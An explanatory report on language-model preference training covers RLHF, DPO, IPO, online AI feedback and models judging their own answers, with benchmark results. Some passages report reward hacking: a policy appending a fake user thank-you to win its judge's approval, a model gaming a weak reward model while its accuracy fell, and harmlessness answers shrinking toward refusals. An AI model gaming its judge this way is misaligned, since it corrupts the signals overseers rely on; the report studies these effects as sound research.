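# Training language models from their own pairwise judgements: online versus offline preference optimisation

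## How preference training works: RLHF, DPO, IPO, and the difference between online and offline

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus, then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). In preference training, which comes next, a judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the winner more likely. Comparisons are popular partly because most people can tell which of two summaries is better faster than they can write a good one.

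At first the judges were mostly paid human labellers. Newer systems use a language model instead, and some use the model being trained, which writes several answers, ranks them and then trains on its own ranking. This is circular to some extent. To understand when it still helps, we need to distinguish where the answers come from (the current model or a dataset collected earlier) from who judges them (people, a separate model or the model itself).

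### From a label to a number

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) includes a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man with a first date at the beach the next day, along with summaries of it by two different models. One summary mentions the beach and a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring. The other adds that this is his first date ever, that they will cycle there, and that he is nervous. Suppose a labeller picks the summary that mentions cycling. The post is the prompt $x$, the chosen summary is the winner $y_w$, and the other is the loser $y_l$. Together they form one preference pair, and a training set contains tens of thousands of these pairs.

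The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It is written $\pi(y|x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is tiny, so researchers use its logarithm. Log-probabilities of −100 or lower are common for a passage of text, which gives a scale for the differences of 20 or 50 that appear below.

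A label records only who won. To learn from it, most methods assume a hidden score $r(x,y)$ for every answer and connect scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a judge prefers $y_1$. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, a lead of 2 about 88%, a lead of 5 about 99.3%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. (That harmless-looking fact is what makes DPO possible.)

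The Bradley-Terry assumption that each answer has a single score rules out circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The combined preferences of people with different tastes can easily be circular. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) counts the reliance on Bradley-Terry as a drawback of both RLHF and DPO.

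### RLHF: fit a score, then chase it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats the hidden score as a real quantity and trains a network to estimate it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known version, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. The method has three steps.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a pretrained GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The resulting model is the starting point for the later steps, and a frozen copy of it is the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

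Step two is the reward model. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this is an efficient way to buy comparisons. The reward model reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, which is just the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the labels. The fit is never close to perfect. Reward models in that study predicted the choices of labellers they had not trained on 69.6% of the time. But the labellers themselves agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was little left to predict.

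In step three the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. In practice, one estimates the divergence from the sampled answer as $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 10 since the start of training has 1 unit subtracted from its reward. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, which matters because its scores can't be trusted on other kinds of answer.

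Text comes in discrete tokens, so one can't simply differentiate the reward with respect to the policy's weights. The usual workaround is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy samples an answer, and a separate network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens in that answer if the actual reward is higher than predicted and lowers it if the reward falls short, keeping each update small. In 2022 human labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. But PPO is complicated to run, because it needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value function, and it generates text inside the training loop.

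In step three, the policy generates new answers at every update, but the reward model's training data stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat steps two and three, collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, but most of their comparisons used answers from the SFT models.

### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can skip the reward model with a few lines of algebra. Start from the RLHF objective and hold the reward fixed. The best possible policy then has an exact formula:

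$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, take the reference model and multiply each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. (To check the formula, rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The KL term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so nothing does better than $\pi^*$.)

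The formula is useless as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, both answers belong to the same prompt, and so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and drops out. What remains depends on one quantity, the difference between the two log-ratios:

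$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

Under the model, the probability that the winner wins is $\sigma(\beta h)$. DPO (direct preference optimisation) picks the policy that makes the observed labels most likely, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

averaged over the dataset. That is an ordinary classification loss. It needs no reward model, no value function and no sampling during training, only the log-probabilities of two stored answers under two models.

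At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and $h = 0$. If training raises the winner's log-probability by 3 and lowers the loser's by 2, then $h = 5$, and the odds of the winner against the loser have grown by a factor of $e^5$, about 148. But $h$ is also 5 if the winner's log-probability *falls* by 10 and the loser's falls by 15. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the DPO and IPO losses control the ratio between the two answers' probabilities without keeping each probability near its reference value.

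A gradient step on the DPO loss raises $\log\pi(y_w|x)$ and lowers $\log\pi(y_l|x)$, with both changes scaled by $\beta$ and by a weight $\sigma(-\beta h)$. The weight is near 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and near 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight could make the model degenerate.

In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO was also far simpler to run, and it spread quickly. In February 2026, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* described it as one of the most widely used methods for preference-based alignment.

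The DPO procedure starts by sampling pairs of answers from the reference model and having people label them. But Rafailov and colleagues say that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets, whose answers may come from a different model. When the original SFT model isn't available, they first fine-tune the reference model on the winning answers so that it more closely resembles the source of the data. The most popular method in the field therefore came with a standard way of using it in which the policy is never trained on judgements of its own answers.

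### IPO: what goes wrong when the labels are too certain

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a different weakness. If $y_w$ always beats $y_l$, the Bradley-Terry model can represent the 100% win rate only with an infinite difference in reward. The formula for $\pi^*$ then gives $y_l$ zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model effectively disappears.

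Preference datasets make preferences look more certain than they usually are. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three labellers will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks like 100%. With enough training, DPO should widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers in each such pair without limit.

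RLHF has the same objective, so it should have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF largely avoids it because the reward model underfits: regularisation keeps the model's scores finite, which keeps the policy near the reference. DPO removes the reward model and so loses this accidental protection.

Their diagnosis is that RLHF and DPO implicitly maximise the log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability of winning. Log-odds have no upper bound. Going from 50% to 60% is worth 0.41 on this scale, and going from 99% to 99.9% is worth 2.3, over five times as much for a much less useful improvement. IPO (identity preference optimisation) maximises $q$ itself, with the same KL penalty. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the penalty always keeps some force. After some algebra this becomes another loss on stored pairs (the original writes $\tau$ where $\beta$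 stands here):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

The derivation counts every pair twice, once with the winner first, where the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, and once with the loser first, where the target is 0. Fitting both at once gives a target halfway between them, $1/(2\beta)$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is $h = 5$. The table compares the two losses at four values of $h$. Training pushes the answers further apart when the slope is negative and brings them back together when it is positive.

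| $h$ | Growth in the odds of winner over loser | DPO gradient weight, $\sigma(-0.1h)$ | Slope of the IPO loss, $2(h-5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.5 | −10 |
| 5 | about 150 times | 0.38 | 0 |
| 20 | about 500 million times | 0.12 | +30 |
| 50 | about $5\times10^{21}$ times | 0.007 | +90 |

DPO's push gets weaker and weaker but always points the same way. IPO stops at 5, and beyond 5 it pulls back, harder the further out the pair has gone. (A third loss that appears in some comparisons, SLiC, is $\max(0, 1-\beta h)$. With the same $\beta$ it pushes at constant strength until $h = 10$ and then does nothing.)

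The table illustrates the shapes of the two losses, not settings anyone would compare in practice, because the same $\beta$ means different things in DPO and IPO. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used 0.1 for DPO and 1.0 for IPO, which puts IPO's target at only 0.5. A weight of 0.007 is also very small, so someone who trains for one pass over the data and stops early may never encounter the problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping helps.

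The IPO paper's evidence comes from toy problems with two to four possible answers and no language model. With two answers, a uniform reference policy and one answer that always wins, DPO gives the winner probability 1 for every $\beta$. IPO gives it 0.993 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.62 with $\beta = 1$, so $\beta$ still controls how close the policy stays to the reference. In a three-answer version, DPO also drove the probability of any answer that had never won a comparison to zero. That looks like the more worrying result for language models, because almost every answer in their data appears exactly once and half of them lost. The argument for IPO is good, but these experiments don't show whether it trains better language models.

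### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

The DPO and IPO losses don't specify where the preference pairs come from. One can minimise either loss using a dataset from last year or pairs that the policy has just written.

Training is *offline* when it uses a fixed set of answers and labels collected beforehand. It is *online* when the current policy writes the answers and a judge labels them while training runs. In *semi-online* or *iterative* training, a recent copy of the policy writes a batch of answers, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on that batch for a while before a newer copy writes the next one.

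*On-policy* and *off-policy* describe only the source of the answers. An update is on-policy if the answers come from the current policy, and off-policy if they come from anything else, including an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

The distinction between online and offline differs from that between on-policy and off-policy, although people often use the terms interchangeably, usually without causing problems. Training on a dataset of answers that the starting model wrote is offline throughout, but the first update is on-policy because the policy is still the starting model. From the second update, the data are off-policy, and they become more so as training continues. An online run could also mix stored pairs into each batch of new ones, which would make part of its learning off-policy. Guo and colleagues mention this possibility and add that it was rare at the time. Their formal definition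 of online requires answers from the current policy, whereas *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats on-policy and off-policy as two varieties of online training.

The terms "online" and "offline" can be misleading in older papers. Stiennon and colleagues call their summarisation work "offline" because they sent comparisons to labellers in large batches, but their PPO step sampled new summaries at every update, so it is online by the definition above. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses "iterated online" for a loop at Anthropic in which crowdworkers chatted with the latest models and the team retrained both the reward model and the policy about once a week. That loop is semi-online with respect to the human labels.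 RLHF uses one dataset for the reward model and another for the policy, so each has to be classified separately.

An appendix to the IPO paper shows one reason the difference between online and offline training matters. In its example, a prompt has only three possible answers, and the dataset compares only the first two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities but doesn't constrain the third, so infinitely many policies are equally optimal, including some that give nearly all their probability to the answer nobody has judged. The proof that IPO has a unique optimal policy requires the data to cover everything the reference model might write. This is impossible for paragraphs of English, so the best one can do is judge the answers the policy is likely to give, which change during training.

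Guo and colleagues measured this mismatch by having GPT-2 Large compute log-probabilities for its own text and for text by another model, PaLM 2-S, on the same prompts. The PaLM 2-S text was clearly less probable. A policy that learns from answers it didn't generate is updated on text it would seldom have written.

Daniele Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that minimising the IPO loss on online pairs amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play, as *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* recounts. This equilibrium is roughly a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for the KL penalty. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are cyclic and no single score describes them.

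None of this shows how large the benefit of online training is. Online training requires generating responses at every step and a judge that is always available, which makes human judges impractical for most purposes. Several groups have since compared online and offline training directly, and the size of the benefit depends on multiple factors.

### Two questions, four cells

Cross the source of the answers with the identity of the judge and there are four cells.

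| | Outside judge | Self-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | DPO or IPO on stored pairs with human labels | The model labels stored answers, then trains on its own labels |
| Fresh answers | PPO against a reward model; DPO with a separate language model labelling each new pair | The model writes new answers and labels them itself |

"Self-judge" covers both the current policy and a frozen copy of the model it started from (a *frozen judge*). A frozen judge's standards stay fixed as the policy changes, whereas a judge that shares the policy's weights changes with every update and may get better or worse. Although an RLHF reward model usually starts as a copy of the SFT model, it counts as an outside judge because it has its own weights and learned its preferences from human labels.

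The grid helps identify comparisons that change both the source of the answers and the judge. Suppose offline DPO on human labels loses to a version in which the policy writes new answers and a large language model labels them. The gain might come from the fresh answers or from a more consistent judge, and we can't tell which from that experiment alone. Similarly, if a self-judging system beats ordinary DPO, the model may be a good judge of its own work, or almost any passable judge might have been enough, given answers from the current policy.

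### How a language model acts as a judge

Guo and colleagues' prompt for judging summaries defines a good summary, explains coherence, accuracy and coverage, gives the original text and two numbered summaries, and ends where the number of the preferred one should follow. The judge doesn't need to generate any text, because its preference can be calculated from the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, rescaled to add up to one. If "1" gets 0.7, the *soft label* is a 70% preference for the first summary. Rounding that to "the first summary wins" gives a *hard label*.

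Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguish this pairwise format from single-answer grading, where the judge sees one answer and scores it. Scores make it possible to rank many answers without comparing every pair, but they may miss small differences between two good answers and are likely to shift if the judge model changes. They also tried giving the judge a reference solution. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. GPT-4 could solve some of the problems it misjudged, but the wrong answer it was shown misled it. Being able to do a task therefore doesn't guarantee being able to grade it, which is a concern when a model grades itself.

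As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on Zheng and colleagues' data, about as often as humans agreed with each other. PaLM 2-L and Gemini Pro agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time on the summaries and dialogues that Guo and colleagues used. Newer models have long since overtaken all three of these 2023-era models.

*Position bias* is the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question by calling GPT-3.5 twice, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1 in 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer 75% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, since near-identical answers differ little in quality. A table in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*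 (2026) gives the scale of position bias as 5–15%. Because this is a different measurement, the figures can't safely be read as a trend, but position bias still needs to be corrected for.

The standard correction for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 0.7 probability of being better when A comes first. After the swap, it gives B 0.7, which leaves A with 0.3. A's average is 0.5, so the judge's preference came entirely from the order. If A instead gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, its average is 0.625, and A does seem better.

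Averaging a judge's probabilities over both presentation orders can understate how strongly it prefers an answer. In a simple model, suppose the judge's true preference for A is $d$ on the log-odds scale and being shown first adds a bonus $b$. The judge's probabilities for A in the two orders are then $\sigma(d+b)$ and $\sigma(d-b)$. Their average is above one half exactly when $d$ is positive, so a hard label is still correct. But with $d = 1$ and $b = 3$ the average is 0.55, where an unbiased judge would give 0.73, so a soft label is much too close to one half. Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting a win only if an answer wins in both orders and calling everything else a tie. Assigning the order at random takes one judgement per pair instead of two, and the bias balances out on average over many pairs, though it may still make any one label wrong.

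Judges have other leanings, notably towards long answers and towards text like their own, and swapping the order does nothing about those.

### The tests

A few datasets and benchmarks recur throughout this literature. TL;DR, the source of the beach-date example, consists of Reddit posts with summaries, to which Stiennon and colleagues added 64,832 human comparisons. The Anthropic helpful and harmless dialogues come from Bai and colleagues. Crowdworkers talked to a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, so training for harmlessness requires reversing those labels. Both sets are old, but *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) still used them as its standard test beds.

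AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, which depends heavily on answer length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) reports that the baseline model's own score was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper's length-controlled version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then sets the length term to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. Length still affects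 the corrected score somewhat. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length, so answer lengths are worth checking when a model gains three or four points, even on the length-controlled version.

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to maths. GPT-4 usually judges the answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer, seeing the two in both orders. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, confidence intervals did not overlap for 87% of model pairs on Arena-Hard, compared with 23% on MT-Bench, so small differences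 on MT-Bench mean very little.

AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard all use a language model to score responses, and researchers often use one to compute win rates on TL;DR and the Anthropic dialogues. When a language model also supplied the training labels, a policy can score well by learning preferences common to both judges, even if people don't share them. Guo and colleagues trained with PaLM 2-L as the judge and tested with Gemini Pro to reduce that risk, and had human raters check the main results.

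## Online AI Feedback: a second language model judges the answers during training

Human judges are too slow for online DPO, so in February 2024 Guo and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, used a second language model as the judge. They called the method Online AI Feedback (OAIF). It belongs in the grid cell for fresh answers and an outside judge, but in one experiment the judge is no larger than the policy, which is close to self-judging.

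### One training step

Each step starts with prompts from a fixed list. The current policy writes two answers to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they usually differ. The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, and the answer with the higher average probability becomes the winner $y_w$. The policy then takes one gradient step on the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss, as it would with stored pairs, and the updated policy writes the answers for the next step. With 128 pairs per step, a run of 12,000 steps needs about 1.5 million pairs and 3 million judgements.

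Treating a fresh pair like a stored one hides a mathematical shortcut. In offline DPO, the policy's weights $\theta$ affect only the loss. In OAIF they also affect which answers the policy writes, and therefore what the judge sees. The full gradient of the average loss has a term for each effect:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}[\ell] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \ell] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big]$$

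OAIF keeps the first term and drops the second. In code, a "stop-gradient" on the sampling and the judging makes the pair and its label count as constants. Estimating the second term would bring back the policy-gradient methods that make RLHF awkward, which is reason enough to drop it. The term may also be undesirable, because it lowers the loss by making the policy write pairs on which the loss is already low, and an easy way to do that is to write one good answer and one terrible one.

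Other groups had already run DPO on fresh answers labelled by a reward model. Unlike a reward model, a prompted judge has no fixed set of training comparisons for the policy to drift away from, and researchers can change its standards by editing the prompt. Guo and colleagues needed to do this after their first helpfulness runs, in which the policy learned to follow its own reply with a message from the user thanking it for being so helpful. They added a line instructing the judge to count this against an answer.

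### Online against offline

In the main experiments, the policy was PaLM 2-XS and the judge was PaLM 2-L, the Extra Small and Large versions of a Google model family. The tasks were TL;DR summaries and the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The offline runs used the stored answers and human labels from the same datasets. Three human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5.

| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Mean score, online / offline |
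|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, DPO | 63.74% | 28.57% | 7.69% | 3.95 / 3.46 |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.60% | 21.20% | 20.20% | 4.08 / 3.44 |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.26% | 35.90% | 3.84% | 4.41 / 3.57 |
| TL;DR, IPO | 64.81% | 31.48% | 3.71% | 3.84 / 2.93 |
| TL;DR, SLiC | 71.43% | 26.98% | 1.59% | 3.85 / 3.23 |

The samples were probably small, since the TL;DR percentages for DPO match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses out of 91 examples, and those for IPO match 35, 17 and 2 out of 54. Even so, 35 wins against 2 losses is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of loss function seems to matter less online, where the three mean TL;DR scores are within 0.11 of each other, than offline, where they span 0.53.

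On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model, as judged by Gemini Pro, dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000. By step 3,500 an offline run has used 448,000 pairs, which would be about seven passes through the human comparisons collected for TL;DR if the run used them all. With that much repetition, one would expect DPO to keep widening the same gaps for no good reason. Online training also repeats prompts, but the model writes new answers to them each time. The drop doesn't explain the human ratings, because Guo and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each method before showing any answers to the raters.

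Raters also compared summaries from four methods at once on TL;DR: online DPO, offline DPO, RLHF and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is RLHF with a language model labelling the reward model's training data). They preferred online DPO's summary 58% of the time, offline DPO's 7%, RLHF's 6% and RLAIF's 3%. The remaining 26% were ties.

A rerun on newer models found smaller gains. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, trained Qwen2-7B with Qwen2-72B as the judge, and used GPT-4-Turbo to measure each method's win rate against the starting model. Online DPO's win rate was 78% against offline DPO's 67% on TL;DR, 90% against 81% on helpfulness, and 84% against 78% on harmlessness. Online IPO did no better than offline DPO on helpfulness (80% against 81%). These win rates aren't directly comparable with the head-to-head percentages from 2024, but online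 DPO's lead of six to eleven points is clearly smaller than wins of eight to one.

### Longer answers

Online DPO also wrote much longer answers than the other methods, which could have inflated its scores. Guo and colleagues checked this by sorting each method's TL;DR summaries into six groups by length and comparing the human scores at similar lengths. Online DPO still scored highest. This is decent evidence that length doesn't fully explain its higher scores, but the comparison doesn't fully isolate length, because the methods may have written short summaries for different posts.

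Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the judge's prompt. On the helpfulness task, they trained one policy with a judge told to prefer the shorter of two answers of similar quality, and another with a judge told to choose the most helpful, honest and *shortest* answer. Average length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40, respectively, and the human score fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26. The SFT model scored 3.19, so the 40-token policy had lost almost all of the gain. The 90-token policy still scored well above offline DPO, which raters gave 3.44 on the same task.

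He and colleagues' rerun with Qwen2 had the same problem with answer length, in both directions. In the helpfulness runs, answers averaged 275 characters with offline DPO and 654 with online DPO. In the harmlessness runs, the online answers shrank from 115 characters to 45, little more than the length of a refusal.

### Two changes at once

The online and offline runs differ in their labels as well as their answers, because people labelled the offline answers and PaLM 2-L labelled the online ones. This is the confound described earlier, and the Qwen2 rerun has it too.

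Some of the other results help to show which difference mattered. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had trained PaLM 2-XS policies against two reward models, one fitted to human labels and the other to labels from PaLM 2-L. On TL;DR, human raters preferred each policy exactly half the time. So PaLM 2-L's labels don't seem to be much better than human ones when both go into a reward model, and better labels alone probably don't explain OAIF's success on summaries. (Harmlessness may be different. There raters judged 88% of the answers harmless with AI labels and 76% with human labels.)

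Guo and colleagues also trained an online DPO policy whose pairs were labelled by RLAIF's reward model instead of by PaLM 2-L directly. This policy beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with ordinary OAIF, as judged by Gemini Pro, even though it used fresh answers and the same loss. The large gains therefore also required a judge that could assess fresh answers well, which a reward model trained on older answers apparently couldn't do. Later experiments at Google DeepMind separate the two factors more cleanly by holding the labels fixed and varying only the answers.

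### A judge the size of the policy

To find out how good the judge has to be, Guo and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with two smaller judges, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-XS. The policy was always PaLM 2-XS. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each alternative, with Gemini Pro as the evaluator.

| Judge during training | vs SFT model | vs offline DPO | vs RLAIF | vs RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
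| PaLM 2-XS (same size as policy) | 82.31% | 35.80% | 41.30% | 50.44% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.93% | 46.71% | 52.45% | 63.89% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.24% | 82.12% | 82.38% | 87.46% |

The policy writes its own answers in every row, so the source of the answers can't explain the differences between rows. Online DPO beats offline DPO more than four times out of five with the L judge, but loses almost two times out of three with the XS judge. Human raters saw a smaller gap between the XS-judged policy and offline DPO. They gave the two 3.41 and 3.46, and RLHF 3.38, which is practically a tie, while the L-judged policy had scored 3.95. In both evaluations, training on fresh answers judged by a weak model did no better than training on stored answers with human labels.

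The same row is still encouraging for self-judging, because a model trained on the judgements of another model its own size, with no human preference labels, performed about as well as one trained with RLHF.

It's surprising that this worked, because PaLM 2-XS is a poor judge. Lee and colleagues measured how often each model agreed with human preferences on TL;DR pairs where the human labeller had been confident. PaLM 2-XS agreed 62.7% of the time, PaLM 2-S 73.8% and PaLM 2-L 78.0%. They suggest that small models do worse partly because they have stronger position bias. At the start of DPO training, a correct label and a wrong one push the policy equally hard in opposite directions, so a judge that is right with probability $p$ gives an average push of $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ times what perfect labels would give. This is 0.25 for XS, 0.48 for S and 0.56 for L. The XS judge's labels therefore still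 push the policy in the right direction on average, though weakly, and an online run can use a very large number of them.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are random. If the judge consistently prefers something people don't, such as padding, the mistakes add up instead of cancelling. The calculation also doesn't explain why L does so much better than S, when 0.56 and 0.48 are fairly close. One possible reason is that agreement on stored pairs is the wrong measurement. As the policy improves, its two answers become harder to tell apart, and a larger judge may be more accurate on close calls, though nobody measured that here.

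In Lee and colleagues' version of this set-up, the judge and the policy were the same size but started from different checkpoints, so the policy was not strictly judging itself. The judge was a general instruction-following PaLM 2-XS, and the policy started from a PaLM 2-XS trained on Reddit summaries. They also ran a stricter test on helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, which this report classes as online training with a frozen judge. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning used the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, as the reward. Human raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

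Judge size doesn't always matter as much as it did on TL;DR:

- In a helpfulness experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the larger PaLM 2-S as the policy. With the XS judge, which is smaller than the policy, it beat offline DPO 59.44% of the time. With the L judge it won 89.26%. So on this task even a weak judge was enough to beat human labels on stored answers.
- Lee and colleagues' RLAIF policies for summarisation beat the SFT model 71% of the time with the L judge and 68% with the XS judge, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. There the judge's labels went into a reward model first, and that model may have been the bottleneck.
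- Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on labels from judges with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The three results were nearly the same, and the smallest judge sometimes did better than GPT-4.

Tao and Li first trained their judges on human preferences from the same dataset, while GPT-4 and the PaLM 2 judges received only a prompt. A small model may be able to learn what people prefer in a particular dataset but still be bad at inferring it from instructions. Tao and Li's experiment was also offline, so their small judges never assessed answers from a changing policy.

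More recent work suggests that a bad enough judge damages the model being trained. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, ran online DPO on small models with several judges and tracked accuracy on seven general benchmarks as well as the win rate. Unlike Guo and colleagues' win rates, theirs came from the same judge that supplied the training labels. When Qwen3-1.7B trained for harmlessness against an old, weak reward model, its win rate reached 98%, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the win rate was 85% and accuracy rose by half a point. Llama-3.2-3B fared worse with the weak reward model, and in one example it answered a question about what naphthalene does by insisting that an election wasn't rigged.

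### Is the judge just a better teacher?

OAIF's large gains came from a judge much stronger than the policy. The policy may simply have been learning from the stronger model indirectly, in which case training it to imitate that model's answers might have worked just as well. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) made this argument about AI feedback in general.

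They noticed that popular training recipes used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. In their own experiments, with base models such as Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, adding GPT-4's preferences after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers often raised the AlpacaEval win rate by more than ten points. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and labelled the preferences, the preference stage added little or nothing. They concluded that AI feedback mostly helps when the judge is stronger than the model that wrote the SFT data.

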